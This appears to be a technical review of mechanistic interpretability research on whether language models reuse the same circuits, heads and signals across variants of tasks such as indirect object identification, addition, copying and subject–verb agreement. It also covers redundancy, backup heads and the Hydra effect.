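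The seven double failures are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. In all three models, circuits for IOI with ordinary names failed on prompts about "Person X" and "Person Y", and vice versa. Direct ablation in GPT-2 small gave the same result. On letter prompts, the name circuit scored 0.62 and the letter circuit scored 0.90. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.65 and the name circuit scored 0.94. So GPT-2's IOI circuit still works with an extra sentence that breaks the supposed algorithm, but fails when the labels change, which should not affect that algorithm.

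One-way transfer is more ambiguous. In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first of eight objects scores 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth object's own circuit. But the eighth object's circuit works well on prompts about the first. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may be distinct but partly overlap.

Some of the one-way results may come from noise in the search for circuits. The threshold for failure accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the circuits found. When the researchers split the data for one variant in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. That is close to the medians for pairs of variants that transfer one way (0.55) and both ways (0.54). Some circuits also perform poorly on their own data. On prompts with lists of three objects,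 Qwen's circuit for those lists scores 0.41, while its circuit for lists of two scores 0.82.

The threshold may also be too lenient, because it excludes only circuits that score too low. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two and still passes, even though this is the kind of excess that revealed S2 hacking. The count of 43 two-way transfers could therefore be too high or too low.

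### One circuit with two mechanisms

Most studies average each edge's importance over many prompts and return a single circuit. If the model uses different edges on different prompts, the averaged circuit may contain both sets and look like one fixed module. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and searching for one circuit.

In Llama, they mixed addition with entity binding. The circuits for the separate tasks were nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit was faithful on both:

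| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The researchers then checked where the mixed circuit's edges came from. Of these edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms rather than found a third that serves both tasks. It does not always combine them successfully. With EAP, a simpler method, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

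A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on a varied set of prompts even when the model uses several mechanisms across them. Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the prompts and then searches for a circuit in each group. To form the groups, they score every edge on every prompt, compress each prompt's pattern of important edges to 20 numbers, and cluster prompts with similar patterns.

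On mixtures of different tasks, the method produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, 100% of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. Four of the seven pairs also had circuits that clearly covered different variants. A random split of the data produced this separation in two of the seven, and for the other pairs the clusters were not consistently better than random ones. Researchers can therefore use the method to find possible differences in mechanism, which they then have to test.

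In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) avoided averaging by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. Their tasks included subject–verb agreement, in which "The book on the table" should be followed by a singular verb and "The books on the table" by a plural one. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise alone would not produce this pattern, since it would also reduce the overlap within groups. The researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

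*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), another study of agreement, found much more stability. It reports that activations from one template can control the verb in another about as well as activations from the same template. The exception was the simplest template, where activations from the others worked but whose own activations were not useful in them. The circuit also kept working after most of six small changes to one template, but not when an adverb was added before the verb. These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, who compared sets of edges, because this study tested the effect of the components' activations.

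Rewording does not always change the edges either. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a test in which the instruction to grade a text was paraphrased. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the original and paraphrased instructions had an edge Jaccard index of 0.75. Two circuits from separate halves of the same data had an index of 0.65 to 0.70, so the paraphrase changed the circuit no more than a new sample did. Paraphrasing an instruction is a milder change than replacing a sentence template, because a new template can move the subject and verb.

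*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* distinguishes testing reuse with the same heads from selecting new heads for each prompt. The researchers gave Pythia-410M strings built from two symbols and chose heads that mediated the effect of the symbols' counts on its answer. When they reworded the end of the prompt, ablating the same heads still removed 64% to 93% of the effect. When they changed the order of the symbols, patching a fixed set of eight heads gave recovery scores from 0.89, where 1 is perfect, down to −0.84, which is worse than no patch. A new search on each ordering might have found heads that work, but it would not have shown that the same heads work across orderings.

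### Predicting success on new inputs

If a model handles every version of a task with the same circuit, it might also be more reliable on versions that nobody has tested. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a way to measure this. Instead of deciding whether an edge is in the circuit, Sun gives each edge e a score:

c(e) = average change in the performance measure when e is ablated

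Each version of the task then has its own ranking of the model's edges. Circuit stability is the average rank correlation between versions. If the task can be divided into versions in several ways, Sun's definition uses the division with the lowest average.

Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and measured Gemma-2-2B's circuits for them. When subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 were linked, they formed roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't change the sum. Gemma's accuracy also varied with the order. It solved 70% of problems with a six-digit number first and a two-digit number second, but only 47% with the order reversed. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family, which suggests that they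 share some components.

Using the same circuit across prompts is desirable only if the same procedure is correct for all of them. Sun showed this with phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using logical expressions made from True, False and operators such as "not". When "not" is the only operator, parentheses don't affect the answer, yet the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. When the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "(not False) and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. A change of circuit is appropriate in this case, and the model's performance was much steadier.

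These results are correlations across a few tasks. Longer numbers, for example, could both change the circuit and make addition harder, without the circuit change causing the difficulty. Sun's measure also counts two circuits as different if they run the same algorithm on different components.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, made predictions about individual problems. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

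For each format, the researchers compared a problem such as "44 + 22" with its opposite, "44 − 22", and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference between its own two answers. They used the model's answers rather than the correct ones so they could trace a circuit even where the model was usually wrong. They defined the circuit as the top 1% of neurons at the last position in the prompt.

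The digit circuit's average Jaccard index was 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish circuit and 0.069 with the Italian circuit. Random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit shares far more neurons with the digit circuit than chance would predict. Accuracy was also highest in English and lowest in Italian. Models with more overlap tended to do better in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

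Within a single format, the models' accuracy was close to zero on problems where the digit circuit contributed little to the answer, and it rose with the circuit's contribution, though the models still often failed when that contribution was high. This makes sense if the circuit handles the calculation but the model can still make mistakes elsewhere, such as in reading the number words.

The researchers checked this causally by copying the digit circuit's activations from one problem into its opposite. The more this shifted the model towards its original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and was much weaker for random neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, a digit circuit traced only on problems the model got wrong had almost no predictive value, perhaps partly because it came from a smaller sample.

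A model's uncertainty about the next token is a simpler measure than the circuit, and it often predicts accuracy better. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty explained 12% of the variation in correctness in English, about the same as the digit circuit's 11%. In Spanish, uncertainty explained 20% and the circuit 5%. The circuit still added information beyond uncertainty in every language.

The amount of overlap also depends on how many neurons the researchers count. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap among all three was highest for a small set of top-ranked neurons and fell as the researchers included lower-ranked ones, which were more specific to one format. This suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons and that each also uses others. Such overlap doesn't show what the shared neurons compute,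 as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge of their own results.

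## The same attention heads carrying different information

The information passing between two components can change from prompt to prompt even if the components and the edge between them stay the same, so comparing heads or edges misses such changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that traces this information for a single prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses the same name mover for both orders of the names in IOI, but that the signals directing its attention are very different for the two orders.

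### How ACC++ finds a signal

A head's attention depends on a score for each pair of positions. If x is the residual stream at the position that attends, and y is the stream at a position it could attend to, then

score = xᵀ Ω y

where Ω is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a fixed strength σₖ:

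score = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(y · vₖ)

A term is large only if x points along uₖ and y points along vₖ, so each pair of directions detects one kind of match between the two positions. The uₖ are at right angles to one another, and so are the vₖ. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. Softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

Because x is the sum of what earlier components wrote, each term can be split again into one contribution per component. ACC++ treats every combination of a component and a direction as a candidate signal, then searches for the ones that matter:

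1. It picks a head and a pair of positions with high attention between them.
2. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate adds to that attention.
3. It removes the candidates one at a time, largest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.
4. It repeats the search for the earlier heads that wrote those signals.

The method searches separately for signals at the position that attends and at the positions it could attend to. For IOI, the threshold was 2.5 times the share of attention each position would get if the head attended evenly, which is 12.5% when there are 20 positions.

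Suppose a head has only two pairs of directions, with strengths σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 1, and the final word, "to", can attend only to "Mary" or "John". The table leaves out a constant that scales the scores.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Written at "to" along u₁ | 1.5, by an earlier head | 0 |
| Written at "to" along u₂ | 0.5, by an MLP block | 3, by the same MLP block |
| "Mary" along v₁ and v₂ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
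| "John" along v₁ and v₂ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Score for "Mary" | (2 × 1.5 × 1) + (1 × 0.5 × 1) = 3.5 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Score for "John" | 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention to "Mary" | 95% | 95% |

On the first prompt, removing the earlier head's output along u₁ leaves both names with a score of 0.5, so attention to "Mary" drops to 50%. Removing the MLP block's output lowers both scores by 0.5 and leaves the attention at 95%, so only the earlier head's output is a signal. On the second prompt, the signal comes from the MLP block and is along the other direction.

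The head attends to "Mary" equally strongly on both prompts, so comparing heads shows no difference. Comparing edges shows one here, but only because different components wrote the signals. If the same component had written both signals, the edges would match too, and only the signals' directions would differ.

In GPT-2 small, the average IOI circuit from ACC++ has 85 nodes (components at particular positions) and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for its predecessor, ACC. Ablating the signals barely altered the residual stream but changed the model's performance on IOI more than ablating random signals did.

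ACC++ explains where heads attend, but it doesn't fully explain what they copy from there. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal.

### Two orders of names

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts using 15 wordings and both orders of the names. If Mary is the recipient, for example, a prompt can begin "When Mary and John" or "When John and Mary". They traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly, listed each circuit's edges and the direction each edge used, and grouped circuits whose lists had a high Jaccard index.

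GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names, and wording made little difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that matched the wording. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not consistently follow either name order or wording. Comparing edges instead of components tended to make the groups clearer, and also including the directions tended to make them clearer still.

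Separate groups can have similar mechanisms. Two of Pythia's groups, which came from prompts about people "working at the store" and "commuting to the station", had highly similar typical circuits. One difference was that head 4.5 was also active at the second "to" in the commuting prompt, perhaps because the model had to distinguish it from the first.

To find out what separated GPT-2's two groups, Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each. For each head, they added up the signals it received in each circuit and compared the two totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits, and those for head 5.9 were almost identical. But for name mover 9.9, the similarity was negative for the signals at "to" and near zero for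 those on the other side of the match.

The researchers used a language model to describe each signal from the passages of ordinary text where it was strongest. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that was described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, one of the inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". The passages used for this description include computer code in which "2" follows "1" or "y" follows "x". When the recipient comes first, the signals have vaguer descriptions, such as words in repeated or parallel structures.

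Franco and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are suggestive rather than conclusive. In a larger test, a second language model used each description to try to tell passages where the signal was strongest from random ones. It did better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Franco and colleagues interpret the difference at head 9.9 as two mechanisms for finding the recipient. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that head 9.9 uses a single variable, the position of the name, with opposite values for the two orders. This would explain the negative similarity at "to", and it fits an earlier result in which Merullo and colleagues steered a name mover away from the first or second name with opposite vectors along one direction. It doesn't obviously explain the near-zero similarity on the other side. The comparison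 also uses only one typical circuit for each order.

On either account, head 9.9 copies the recipient's name for both orders, even though its inputs change. The earlier finding that IOI and Colored Objects share 78% of their heads does not show whether those heads also receive the same inputs, because the figure would be the same either way.

Comparing heads can also make two circuits look more different than they are. When the recipient comes second, head 3.2 receives signals at the attending position that closely match those head 4.7 receives when the recipient comes first. The two heads may be handling the same information, but the Jaccard index counts them as a difference between the circuits.

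### Four languages

Franco and colleagues then translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran it on mGPT, a multilingual model. The 800 prompts covered four languages, four wordings and both orders of the names. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in every language.

The languages only partly shared the signals. mGPT's circuits grouped first by the order of the names, which suggests that some signals are common to all four languages. Within each of those groups, the circuits separated by language, though Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the others. Gemma-2 2B's circuits also grouped by language, but not by name order.

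The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with standard measures of how far apart the languages are. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 with syntactic distance and 0.88 with genetic distance, which reflects how closely the languages are related by descent. In Gemma, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

This is weak evidence, because four languages give only six pairs and each language appears in three of them. Four other measures of linguistic distance, including phonological and geographic distance, did not correlate significantly with the circuits in Gemma. Related languages also share many spellings, such as "restaurante" in Spanish and Portuguese, which could make their signals more alike even without shared grammar.

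The circuit distance also counts two signals as different if different components wrote them, even if both signals lie along the same direction. Some of the language-specific signals may therefore carry the same information from different sources. The results show that the same components can communicate differently across languages, but they don't show that any head performs a different function in each language.

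### Several jobs in one head

A head's function can differ between inputs too. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had previously studied for its role in tracking the width of a line of text. For that job, it attends from one line break to an earlier one. On ordinary text, they found that it also does two unrelated things:

- It links the two parts of a year. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
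- It links the parts of a long word, for example attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Circuit studies of line breaks and of dates could both include this head, even though it does a different job in each.

A head that uses different features on different inputs may still have a single function. Luger and colleagues also examined a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions. It used one set of features for those questions, another for classifying sentiment and another for a dialogue. In each case, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant, then copied that content. Features that were almost at right angles in the residual stream became similar after passing through the head's key weights. The researchers' best guess is that the head has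 a single function, though they examined only a few examples.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for several computations inside each component of GPT-2 small. They applied singular value decomposition to the weights of every head and MLP block, then trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. On IOI, removing 91% of the directions lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.70. On choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, removing 97% lowered it from 0.77 to 0.75.

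The result for the greater-than task is less clear. With 95% of the directions removed, the model made its original prediction only 33% of the time, but a different prediction could still be correct because many later years are valid answers.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined the first, seventh and 28th directions in head 9.6, another name mover. The first responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token in the text as to any other. The seventh separates people from actions. In one sentence, its value is +2.87 for "Jerry" and −4.33 for "went". The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. For "Kevin", the value falls from 5.22 at the first mention to 2.07 at the second.

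The researchers call these independent computations, but the last two could both serve the single job of finding names, and the first may only reflect the head being idle. They also acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes the model to do. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence of unrelated functions because its behaviours occur on different kinds of text.

### Why several directions are not yet superposition

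All of these heads can do several jobs without superposition, because even a head with only 64 dimensions, like those in GPT-2 small, has room for a few features at right angles to each other. Luger and colleagues make this point by comparing heads with neurons. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated features, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write each feature along a different direction, so later components can distinguish the features from that head's output alone. The researchers have not determined whether the head with three behaviours involves superposition.

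Singular value decomposition produces perpendicular directions for any matrix, so the right angles in the study by Ahmad and colleagues are not evidence against superposition either. If a head stored 100 overlapping features, the method would still return at most 64 perpendicular directions for its query-key matrix, and some would mix several features.

According to *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), an attention head could respond to more features than it has directions if each feature used a small combination of directions. With 64 directions there are 2,016 possible pairs, so a head could respond to many more than 64 features, though with some interference.

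*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found a different arrangement in a preliminary experiment with small trained models. When a head had too few dimensions for its features, most directions still matched a single feature. The extra features mainly shared the weakest direction, where the model could not distinguish them and sometimes matched the wrong pair.

Most signals that ACC++ finds use a single direction, which looks more like one feature per direction than like combinations of directions. But ACC++ stops once it has removed enough directions to lower the attention, so it favours signals with few directions. A search for the strongest causes would also tend to miss features that share a weak direction.

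### Features spread across heads

A feature could also be spread across several heads, much as an ordinary feature can be spread across several neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed this as attention head superposition. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on patterns in which an earlier word and the current word together determine the next one. They chose patterns that a single head could not combine without errors, because what a head copies depends only on the word it attends to. When there were more patterns than heads, the model spread each pattern across at least two heads.

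*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes that the researchers behind this example later decided it was not quite attention head superposition. Two heads are enough for the task, one that copies the word it attends to and one that suppresses it.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) gives a clearer case in a small model. With enough heads, each regression task gets its own pair of heads, one positive and one negative. With two tasks and only three heads, the tasks have to share. All three heads contribute to both tasks, and the third is negative for one task and positive for the other.

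Two studies tested the idea in real language models. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. It had 100,000 features, each of which could move information using any combination of the layer's heads. In a second version, each feature had to use a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the original layer as well as the first did, and its features more often connected unrelated words. The researchers took these results as moderate evidence for superposition across heads.

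*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small units. Each unit writes along one direction, and only 64 are active at a time. About 25% of the units corresponded to several of the original heads.

Both results could partly reflect duplicate heads. If two heads do the same thing, a feature that can use both will be more efficient than one restricted to either, even if the model has plenty of room. One of He and colleagues' examples, a unit that predicts a repeated "you", is divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads. GPT-2's three name movers and their backups are a similar case. Superposition would require different features to overlap within the same group of heads, rather than several heads repeating one feature.

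*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that heads can depend on one another more closely than duplicates would. In the small model it studied, heads gave the correct word only about 80% of their attention on average. Focusing one head's attention more sharply often made the model perform worse when the other heads were active. The heads' effects therefore do not simply add up, but this result does not identify any overlapping features.

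In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some features were spread across attention heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any one head but clear when several are examined together. The heads that jointly handle line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku do not qualify, because each can be understood separately.

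*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) split a model's attention weights into specialised parts and found that these usually span several heads. This is further evidence that a head is often the wrong unit to study, but a part can span several heads without overlapping with other parts. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions in total, so hundreds of features could each use several heads and still be at right angles to one another.

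## Different circuits that do the same job in Pythia models

GPT-2's name mover copies the recipient's name even when the signals directing its attention change. A circuit's edges can also change without any clear change in what the circuit does. Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words in a copying task were. They used ACDC, which found different edges for rare and common words, but a circuit found on one kind of word usually worked on the other. They call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

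### Copying rare and common words

The researchers used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The correct next word was the target. This is a longer version of the induction task, and the rule is the same however rare the words are.

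Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across frequency bands. This left four bands of 703 words each. An even rarer band had only 97 suitable words, so they analysed it separately. For a control condition, they mixed the four bands, choosing words in proportion to their frequency.

For each of the five conditions, the researchers drew three independent samples of words and prompts and ran ACDC on each. With five models, this produced 75 circuits. The repeated samples show how much circuits differ when only the sample changes. Each model had a single ACDC threshold, chosen on the control condition, so differences between bands cannot come from different thresholds.

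The four larger models copied the target correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Pythia-70M did so only 30% of the time in the rarest of the four bands and 67% in the most common. In the larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Removing a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to almost zero in all five models.

### Why the circuits look specialized

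The table compares the edges of circuits found on different draws from the same band with those of circuits from different bands. The last column gives the number of edges that appear in every condition and every draw, as a share of the edges in the average circuit.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Edges in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 65.5% |
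| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 37.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 24.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 24.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 15.4% |

In all five models, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands. The gap is small, between 0.013 and 0.032, but statistically significant for each of them, which means that word frequency has some effect on the edges ACDC keeps. All the circuits overlap far more than chance would predict. Random edge sets the same size as Pythia-1.4B's small circuits would have an overlap index of about 0.014.

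The fall from 65.5% to 15.4% suggests that larger models use more separate circuits for rare and common words. Circuits for rare words are also larger in the four larger models, and they transfer better. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, compared with 71.7% in the other direction.

However, the last column counts an edge only if it appears in all 15 circuits, so any noise in the search lowers the figure. This noise is greatest in the largest model. Within a single band, 68% to 73% of edges recur in all three draws for Pythia-70M, but only 21% to 27% do for Pythia-1.4B. When the researchers calculated the shared fraction separately for each draw and averaged the fractions, it fell from 73.7% to 27.2% instead.

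### Testing the edges on other bands

If an edge is specialized for rare words, it should help with rare words more than with common ones. Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added further edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on each band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the circuit's own band

An efficiency of 100% means the added edges raise accuracy as much on the other bands as on their own, and an efficiency near 0% means they raise it only on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the common edges alone had an accuracy of 12.4%. The added edges raised this by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

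The paper defines the added "band-specific" edges as those found in only one condition. But the reported gains equal the entire difference between the common edges and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include everything outside the common set, even edges that four of the five conditions share. If so, the 81% to 97% range mainly shows that whole circuits transfer. Edges found in only one condition add almost nothing to accuracy, which is separate evidence against specialization.

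Those single-condition edges also depend heavily on the sample. Only 1% to 2% of them recur in all three draws, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to every condition. Yet circuits from different draws of the same band work about equally well on each other's prompts.

Most of the accuracy comes from edges that several bands share. In models above 70M, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy. The sets of these edges differ between bands, but in Pythia-1.4B they overlap more than the full circuits do, with an average Jaccard index of 0.656 compared with 0.366. They include the induction mechanism. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that attend from the end of the prompt to the target are in the part common to every condition.

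A circuit's own band still has a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which is statistically significant in every model. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, which replaces activations with values from a corrupted prompt. When they used zeros instead, the advantage fell to at most 1.2 points, but the circuits in the three largest models scored below 0.4%, leaving almost nothing to compare. When they used average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, but the estimates for those three models were larger, about 5 to 7 points. The results are strong evidence against separate mechanisms, but they don't exclude a slight preference for some edges.

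Two further checks support this conclusion. EAP-IG selected quite different edges from ACDC (Jaccard index 0.28 to 0.60), yet its circuits also had little advantage on their own band, at most 4.6 points. The researchers then copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In models above 70M, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as for two prompts from the same band. This second check is weaker evidence because the layer that worked best was often near the output (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M). By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so copying it doesn't test how the model found that answer.

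In all five models, predictions settle in later layers for rare words than for common ones. The delay in Pythia-1.4B is about seven of its 24 layers. The cause is unknown, but it is not the search for circuits, because the full models show nearly the same timing as the extracted circuits.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Whether two circuits appear to differ also depends on how researchers test them. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B, but not the edge from A to head C. An edge-level test keeps A's output to B and corrupts its output to C. A source-level test keeps all of A's outputs, because A is the source of at least one selected edge. The source-level test therefore includes many connections that the search rejected.

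Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the edges common to all conditions. The table gives the accuracy in each case and for the full circuits at edge level.

| Model | Common edges, edge level | Common edges, source level | Full circuit, edge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30% | 51% | 42% |
| Pythia-160M | 62% | 95% | 92% |
| Pythia-410M | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 42% | 99% | 93% |
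| Pythia-1.4B | 12% | 97% | 88% |

In Pythia-1.4B, the source-level and edge-level scores differ by 85 percentage points. The common edges alone rarely produce the right answer, but a researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that they explain almost everything. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level evaluation as the main measure of faithfulness. They note that most circuit studies have kept all the outputs of the selected components.

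The source-level result is still useful for studying component reuse because it shows that the components attached to the common edges can copy words from every band if all their outputs remain intact. The strictly shared edges alone are not sufficient to do this.

### A task with two real mechanisms

The failure to find specialization is informative only if these tests can detect it. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first word of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find where the last word had appeared earlier and copy what followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table it had memorised in training.

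Seven models learned both the copying rule and the memorised table. In six of them, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised table depended on MLP blocks. In one model, ablating the heads in layers 1 to 3 reduced copying accuracy from 100% to 0% but left accuracy on the memorised table at 100%.

The researchers then ran their usual analysis on those six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The analysis can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are clearly separate, but it might miss a subtler difference in a model trained on ordinary text.

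Makou and colleagues also repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" when the subject and the noun nearest the verb differed in whether they were singular or plural. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the three bands with matched word lengths. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuit's accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did better on their own band by a statistically significant margin, which was 1.9 percentage points.

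Other patterns did not recur. Circuits for rare subjects were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits for common subjects transferred better than circuits for rare ones. The earlier asymmetry was therefore probably due to the size of the copying circuits. The agreement circuits scored zero on the copying task, so the high transfer between bands is not just due to a lenient test.

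ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all prompt positions at once, so it cannot show whether different bands use the same edge at different positions. A separate check found very small differences of this kind, but did not test whether they affect the output. The study also did not examine features inside components, so it could miss an edge that carries different information for rare and common words, as happens at GPT-2's head 9.9.

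### Redundant paths and backup heads

Redundancy in the model probably explains much of the variation. Suppose either of two paths, P and Q, can carry the information to the output on its own, and ACDC tests P first. For rare words, deleting P changes the output by slightly less than the threshold, so ACDC deletes P and then has to keep Q. For common words, deleting P changes the output by slightly more than the threshold, so ACDC keeps P and may then be able to delete Q. The two circuits would then have a Jaccard index of 0, even though both do the job and deleting P had almost the same effect in both cases.

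The edges found in only one condition seem to be near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. When Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by their EAP-IG scores, 59% to 84% of these edges fell outside a circuit of the same size, compared with 20% to 32% of the edges common to every condition. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes part of the instability to the fact that an edge's importance, even when measured exactly, varies from one prompt to the next. An average over a limited sample can therefore put an edge on either side of the cut-off. The choice of method also matters. Wu and colleagues proposed CEAP, an alternative to EAP-IG whose circuits were at least as stable across new samples and about equally faithful.

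When Wang and colleagues ablated the main name movers in GPT-2 small, the backup name movers compensated, a well-studied case of redundancy. The negative name movers also compensated by reducing the correct name's score less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it.

A backup head may already be partly active in the intact model. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), backup head 10.6 gives 29% of its attention to the correct name in that model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference, compared with 0.21 after the main name movers are removed. A search that tests one head at a time in the intact model could easily miss it.

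This kind of compensation is known as the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it with a simple model:

y = x + f

Here x is one component's contribution, f is a later component's, and y is the output. Normally x equals some value u and f is 0, so y equals u. If a researcher ablates the first component by setting x to 0, f becomes u and y does not change. The first component then looks irrelevant, even though it normally supplies the whole output.

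Ablating x can also leave y unchanged because a later component cancels whatever the first one writes. If f always equals −x, y is 0 with or without the ablation. An ablation with no effect therefore does not show whether the ablated component has a backup or the model discards its output.

Chen and colleagues argue that backups cannot explain their two IOI circuits, which share only 4.1% of their edges, because a backup responds to damage and these circuits coexist in normal operation. They then found 20 good circuits for IOI, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. One circuit had only three edges, and they could still find a good circuit after excluding any one of them.

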